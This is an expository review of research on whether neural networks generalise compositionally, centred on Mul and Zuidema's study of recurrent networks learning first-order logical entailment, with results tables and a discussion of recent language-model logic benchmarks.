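They define a training set as fair if a very simple learner can solve the whole task after training on it. The learner receives each example as a tree with the correct value at every node, and memorises which inputs produce which output for each operation. To learn "if … then …", for example, it needs all four combinations of true and false. It doesn't need every sentence, because "not false" and "true" count as the same input.

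In Bowman and colleagues' task, the operations include pairs of quantifiers, such as "all" in one sentence and "no" in the other. Each pair takes as input the relation between the two nouns and the relation between the two verbs. Only the De Morgan pairs give the result for "all" and "no", or for "not all" and "some", when the nouns match and the verbs are opposites. Without them, the simple learner's table has no entry for these cases. The training data were also consistent with the rule that only identical sentences are equivalent.

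This objection is reasonable, but the simple learner is itself local. It keeps a separate table for each pair of quantifiers and has no entry for the meaning of "all" alone. A learner that gave each quantifier a single meaning could use every other training pair containing "all" or "no", and might work out De Morgan's laws from those. It is not known whether the data constrain the meanings enough for this. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) raises the related problem that it is unclear whether the definition gives a sufficient or a necessary condition for fairness. If the condition is only sufficient, a network might be able to pass a test that violates it.

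Geiger and colleagues also built a test that was fair by their definition, and ordinary networks failed that too. Its sentences had two quantifiers, as in "every tall kid happily kicks every rock", and the networks had to label each pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither, so guessing would score 33 per cent. The plain tree network got 53.7 per cent right and an LSTM got 52.5 per cent, although the LSTM scored 98.4 per cent on its training examples. Two tree networks that aligned the sentences and processed them together, part by part, reached 80.2 and 90.3 per cent. Geiger and colleagues blame the design of the ordinary networks, most of which compress each sentence into one vector before comparing the two. The networks that Veldhoen and Zuidema tested have the same bottleneck.

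The De Morgan test therefore doesn't show that tree networks can't learn these laws from suitable examples. But the criticism of the random split is still valid, since networks with 99 per cent accuracy failed on simple equivalences between familiar words. The results on the fair test also make it less likely that missing examples were the whole problem.

### What the learner brings, and what the data contain

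When the data fit more than one rule, the learner's starting point matters more. Alhama and Zuidema (2018), in *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training*, studied this using an earlier experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues on seven-month-old infants. The infants heard two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as ABA ("le di le") or ABB ("le di di"). They then reacted differently to the two patterns even when all the syllables were new, as in "ba po ba" and "ba po po". Marcus and colleagues found that a simple recurrent network could not do this, and argued that such networks can't extend a rule to items unlike those in training.

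Alhama and Zuidema confirmed the SRN's failure over 160 settings per pattern. On an enlarged test, it significantly favoured the right pattern in 39 per cent of runs for ABB but only 2 per cent for ABA, probably because immediate repetitions are easier to learn. They then took an echo state network, whose internal connections stay fixed during training, and added a delay line, which passes along copies of earlier syllables. They also pre-trained the network on a changing supply of new syllables. It learned a general rule only with both changes. Infants also come to such an experiment with some wiring and months of experience, so a network that starts from nothing is a poor model of them.

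Natural text poses another difficulty, because nobody knows the exact rules behind it. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) generated text from a known grammar. They derived it automatically from 500,000 parsed sentences, and it has about 2.5 million rules, each with a probability, so they could calculate the lowest perplexity that any model could achieve. A small model of the GPT-2 type, which predicts the next word, reached a perplexity of 192.8, about 5 per cent above the limit of 183.1. A model of the DeBERTa type, which fills in a missing word, reached 71.1, which is 11 per cent above its limit of 63.9.

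With a known grammar, researchers can also check whether their methods for interpreting networks find the right rules. However, the test sentences were random draws from the same grammar as the training sentences, so a network could score near the limit by learning only local patterns. The generated text also lacks some of the regularities of English. A GPT-2 model trained on the original sentences reached a perplexity of 115.0.

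### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

All these scores measure behaviour. Vegner and colleagues explain when behaviour is evidence of the systematic representations that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Passing a test is no evidence of them if a network could pass it without being systematic, as with the 99 per cent on the random split. If the test does require systematic behaviour, a network that passes may well have systematic representations, though this isn't certain. In the arithmetic study, examining the GRU's internal states revealed a running total and little sign of the values of phrases.

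A network that fails a valid test may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them. If the De Morgan test is valid, the plots favour the first explanation, because they show no common geometric pattern for equivalence.

Diagnostic classifiers can't fully settle such questions, because a network doesn't necessarily use the information that a classifier finds in it. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that failed a new kind of task even though its internal states contained the variables it needed. The correlation of 0.95 in the arithmetic study is good evidence that the GRU's hidden states contain something close to a running total. To show that the GRU also relies on that total, researchers would have to change it in the hidden state and see whether the answer changes to match.

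## First-order logic without parse trees: the 2019 study with Mathijs Mul

Bowman and colleagues' data had more problems than the missing De Morgan pairs. In his master's thesis under Zuidema, *Recognizing Logical Entailment* (2018), Mul raised nine objections to their data and models and designed a new task to address them. Mul and Zuidema published the main results in *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization* (2019).

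### Faults in the earlier data

The most serious fault was that many labels were wrong. For example, Bowman's program labelled "all turtles walk" and "all turtles don't move" as independent, although they can't both be true. Mul relabelled one of the training sets using first-order logic, the standard formal logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". He left out sentences with "most", which this logic can't express. Relabelling changed 45.3 per cent of the remaining labels, and all the disagreements he checked by hand were mistakes in the old data.

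The tree networks' 99 per cent accuracy on the old labels meant that they could imitate a faulty program. Mul then trained them on a new set with first-order labels. The plain tree network still got 98.0 per cent right, and the tensor tree, a larger version that also multiplies the numbers in the two vectors with each other, got 98.4 per cent. The baseline that only adds up word vectors fell from 93.0 per cent in Mul's replication to 78.0 per cent.

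Mul also thought the old task was too easy. Its sentences had at most five words, and each kind of word had its own slot, so only the position of a single "not" was uncertain. "Not all" counted as one word, so the networks didn't have to learn how "not" changes the meaning of "all". The nouns formed two symmetrical branches, with warthogs under mammals and turtles under reptiles. Each training set contained about 4 per cent of all possible pairs, and the networks needed parse trees.

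### A new language and a theorem prover

The new language has two quantifiers ("all" and "some"), five nouns ("Romans", "Italians", "Germans", "Europeans" and "children") and four verbs ("fear", "hate", "like" and "love"). The verbs take an object, so the same noun can appear at either end of a sentence. "Not" can precede the first quantifier, the verb and each noun, so a sentence has five to nine words. One example is "not all Germans not fear some not children".

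This gives 6,400 sentences and 40.96 million ordered pairs. Mul and Zuidema trained their networks on just under 30,000 pairs, 0.07 per cent of the total, and no test sentence occurred in training.

Two existing programs supplied the labels. Prover9 searches for a proof by assuming that the premise is true and the conclusion false, then deriving consequences until two contradict each other. If Prover9 runs out of time, Mace4 searches for a counterexample, a small imaginary world in which the premise is true and the conclusion false. Both programs receive background facts, such as that all Romans are Italians. The relation between two sentences follows from the answers to at most four questions: whether the first entails the second, whether the second entails the first, whether both can be true, and whether both can be false.

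Take "all Italians love some Romans" and "all Romans love some Italians":

1. Pick any Roman, say Giulia. She is Italian, because all Romans are.
2. By the first sentence, she loves some Roman, say Paolo.
3. Paolo is Italian too, so Giulia loves some Italian. The same reasoning works for every Roman, so the first sentence entails the second.
4. For the reverse, imagine a world with only two people. Giulia, a Roman, loves Marco from Milan, and Marco loves nobody. All Romans love some Italian, but Marco is an Italian who loves no Roman. The second sentence therefore doesn't entail the first.

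The correct label for this pair is forward entailment. Reversing the pair makes it reverse entailment, and pairing either sentence with itself makes it equivalence. The word-sum baseline can't distinguish these cases because both sentences consist of the same five words.

### One network for both sentences

Mul and Zuidema's model is called Siamese because the same network, with the same weights, encodes both sentences. It reads the first sentence word by word and ends with a hidden state, a vector of 128 numbers, then does the same for the second. The comparison layer and the classifier on top follow Bowman and colleagues' design. Because the network encodes the sentences separately, each vector has to contain whatever information the comparison might need.

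The table gives averages over five training runs, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | Uses a parse tree | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-sum baseline | No | 55.9% | 51.3% ± 0.5 |
| Plain tree | Yes | 83.0% | 81.7% ± 9.8 |
| Tensor tree | Yes | 99.0% | 94.1% ± 0.3 |
| SRN | No | 97.9% | 87.3% ± 0.5 |
| LSTM | No | 100.0% | 94.6% ± 2.0 |
| GRU | No | 100.0% | 96.0% ± 0.6 |

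So a network can learn this task without a parse tree. It is less clear whether sequential networks are better at it than tree-shaped ones. The LSTM's lead over the tensor tree is half a point, well within its spread across runs. The GRU's lead of 1.9 points is more reliable, but its sentence vectors had 128 numbers and the trees' had 25. Mul also penalised large weights in the tree networks but not in the sequential ones. Neither the thesis nor the paper includes a test of a tree network with gates, like the one Zuidema had built with Le.

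In *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018) got the opposite result on propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words like "and" and "or". Their tree-shaped networks beat LSTMs. This may be because their formulas nest inside one another, whereas every sentence in Mul's language follows one template, so a word's position gives most of the information a tree would. It may also be because their tree networks had separate weights for each logical operator.

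Mul gave the sequential networks the grouping as well, by leaving the brackets in the sentences. The GRU scored 96.2 per cent, almost the same as before, while the LSTM fell to 90.6 and the SRN to 82.4.

### Longer sentences

In this language, a sentence's length depends only on how many times it contains "not". A network that has learned how "not" works in each position should therefore handle any number of them. In the first test, reported in full only in the thesis, Mul trained the networks on sentences of five to seven words, with at most two "nots", and tested them on sentences of eight and nine words. In the second, the training sentences had five, seven or eight words, and the test sentences had six or nine.

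| Network | Trained on 5–7, tested on 8 and 9 | Trained on 5, 7 and 8, tested on 6 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| SRN | 47.9% | 28.8% |
| GRU | 51.9% | 90.4% |
| LSTM | 54.5% | 88.8% |

The paper presents the second test in detail but says of the first only that scores were low. Mul attributes the difference to the gap at six, which is a cue to the network that other lengths exist, whereas an unbroken run of lengths suggests that there are none.

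A simpler explanation may be that the second training set included sentences with three "nots", and that much of the second test used sentences no longer than those the networks had already seen. The language has 1,600 six-word sentences and only 400 nine-word ones, so if the test pairs were a random sample, about 64 per cent of them contained only six-word sentences, which fall between two training lengths. This can't explain the whole score, because even if the GRU got all of those pairs right, it would still need nearly three quarters of the pairs with a nine-word sentence to reach 90.4 per cent. The GRU apparently could generalise from three "nots" to four, but not reliably from two to three.

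Training on lengths five to eight, with no gap, and testing on nine would help distinguish the two explanations, but neither text reports such a test. The SRN did much worse with the gap than without it, which also counts against the idea that a gap is enough.

### New words

For the new-word tests, Mul and Zuidema gave the GRU fixed 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, so that they could add a word after training by supplying its vector. They took the best of five trained networks, which scored 97.1 per cent on the ordinary test, and replaced words in the test sentences with new ones. Some replacements were synonyms, while others only had to stand in the same relations to the remaining words, as "Venetians" does when it replaces "Romans".

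The table shows some of the swaps. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so a larger number means less similar vectors.

| Original word | Replacement | Cosine distance | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | adore | 0.57 | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| hate | detest | 0.56 | 97.4% | 48.2% |
| Romans | Milanese | 0.72 | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| Germans | Polish | 0.37 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
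| Germans | Dutch | 0.40 | 96.8% | 78.3% |
| Germans | Spanish | 0.50 | 96.8% | 62.9% |
| children | linguists | 0.92 | 98.3% | 86.3% |

Mul and Zuidema also replaced all five nouns at once. Accuracy was 86.7 per cent with Parisians, French, Polish, Eurasians and students, but 59.0 per cent with animals, 56.3 with religious groups, and 58.2 with American groups such as Clevelanders and Ohioans. The animal and religious sets are slightly flawed because the labels assume relations that don't hold: rabbits aren't rodents, and Orthodox believers are Christians. The American set doesn't have this flaw, but its accuracy was similar. The three lower scores are above chance, but only five to eight points above the word-sum baseline's score with familiar words.

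Mul and Zuidema concluded that a "memorize-and-interpolate" account, in which networks store their training examples and generalise only to close neighbours, can't explain the results on new lengths and new words. For new words, they argue that similarity to a training word doesn't predict success. "Adore" is about as far from "love" as "detest" is from "hate", yet one substitution works and the other fails.

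This rules out a simple version of the account, in which a new word works if its cosine distance from the old one is small enough. A network that generalises locally could still depend on which known word is nearest. For example, "adore" may be closer to "love" than to any other verb in the language, while "detest" may be closer to "fear" than to "hate", but neither text gives those distances. Cosine distance also counts all 50 numbers in a vector equally, whereas the GRU's learned weights can make some matter far more than others. The sharp drop on new topics is also roughly what local generalisation predicts. The tests do show that the GRU can use a suitable word vector in sentence patterns it has learned. They all use one trained network, so we don't know whether another would fail on the same words.

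### What the hidden states contain

The thesis also reports results from diagnostic classifiers applied to the best GRU from the main experiment. The classifiers identified a word's depth in the parse tree with 99.1 per cent accuracy, its type (quantifier, noun, verb or negation) with 99.9 per cent, and whether "not" directly preceded it with 99.5 per cent. They were less accurate on the word's position in the sentence, at 75.3 per cent, though most errors were off by only one place.

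The figure for depth is weak evidence that the GRU had learned the tree structure. Depth takes only three values here, and the template is so rigid that a word's type, its half of the sentence and a nearby "not" largely determine its depth. Mul warned against concluding that the GRU works recursively.

The classifier was only 62.5 per cent accurate on monotonicity direction, that is, whether a broader or a narrower word can replace the current word. It mostly recognised words with no direction, but often confused the two directions. This is surprising, because direction determines many of the entailments in the task. The worked example above depends on it, because the first noun narrows from "Italians" to "Romans" after "all", and the last noun broadens from "Romans" to "Italians" after "some".

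The GRU may still use this information in a form that a linear classifier can't decode. Each "not" that applies to a word reverses its direction, so the direction depends on whether the number of reversals is odd or even, which a linear model can't compute from the separate parts. But the result does suggest that the GRU doesn't store the direction explicitly, as a program following the rules of monotonicity would.

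### Quantifier patterns and vocabulary

None of the zero-shot tests held back a pattern of quantifiers from training, although that is where the tree networks of 2017 had failed. The theorem prover can label De Morgan pairs, so the new training data could include them. Each sentence in a pair opens with "all", "some", "not all" or "not some", which gives 16 ordered combinations, and the training set had about 2,000 examples of each. A network could therefore learn each combination separately and still do well on new lengths and new nouns.

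One experiment in the thesis comes close to this question. Mul trained a separate GRU on each of the 16 combinations, with about 7,000 examples each, and these GRUs averaged 91 per cent. The GRU trained on all combinations together scored 96 per cent with only about 2,000 examples of each. Something it learned from one combination evidently helped with others. This may have been logic, as Mul suggests, but the full training set also contained far more examples of the nouns and verbs. A direct test would leave every pair that combines, say, "not all" with "some" out of the training data and test on those pairs. To meet the fairness objection, the remaining data would have to determine the answers.

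The small vocabulary matters too. *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2018) used similar sentences, with two quantifiers and optional negation, but with 100 words in each class of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The models had to choose between entailment, contradiction and neither. After 500,000 training examples, an LSTM got 95.6 per cent right and a plain tree network 96.0.

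The LSTM and the plain tree made a systematic error that these averages don't show. On the examples where the answer was "neither" only because the content words differed, they scored 26.9 and 31.1 per cent. Both had learned the quantifiers and negation but failed to keep track of the other words. For instance, they treated "every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" as entailing "every wild baker sells some rock", as if the only change were the missing adverb. Doubling the size of the vectors didn't help.

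Only a tree network that aligned the two sentences word by word was nearly perfect, scoring 99.85 per cent overall and 98.1 per cent on the difficult examples. Geiger and colleagues call it highly task-specific, since its design builds in the matching that the other networks had to learn. Mul and Zuidema's GRU compressed each sentence into one vector, as the failing networks did, but it had to distinguish only nine nouns and verbs.

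### First-order entailment in present language models

Large language models now do well on such problems without special training on an artificial language. In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) gave models three to five premises and asked which of six conclusions followed. The sentences, such as "a human chased a donkey that chased it", belong to the two-variable fragment of first-order logic. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, got 98.8 per cent right. It also scored 98.7 per cent at constructing counterexamples, which Mul used Mace4 to do, and 95.3 per cent at translating sentences into formulas.

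A model that answers well doesn't always have these other skills. GPT-4o, which lacks o3's training in reasoning, picked the right conclusions in 86.3 per cent of cases but built a correct counterexample in only 10.0 per cent.

Rabern and colleagues also replaced the content words with nonsense, as in "a borogove snicker-snacked a tove". Average accuracy on conclusions was 84.4 per cent with nonsense words and 83.0 per cent in English. The GRU's scores fell a lot with new nouns, but it had to get the relations between those nouns from their vectors, whereas the premises of the nonsense problems contain all the relevant information.

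The topic of a logic problem can still affect how accurately newer models solve it. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated problems with up to 20 reasoning steps and tested eight models on them. The problems used only properties of single things, not relations like "love". Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model. Accuracy fell as problems grew deeper or wider or included more irrelevant rules, and it varied between topics such as food and mathematics even when the logical structure was identical.

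Some trained models also still struggle with inferences of unseen lengths. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025), T5 and GPT models trained on syllogistic inferences without the shortest ones did poorly on those. Models trained on all lengths handled them almost perfectly.

AI systems now also write proofs that pass proof checkers. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in "The Mathocalypse" that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture had been a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. With these new proofs, an AI system does the reasoning and a conventional program checks it, whereas in Mul and Zuidema's study a theorem prover did the reasoning and the networks learned to predict its results.
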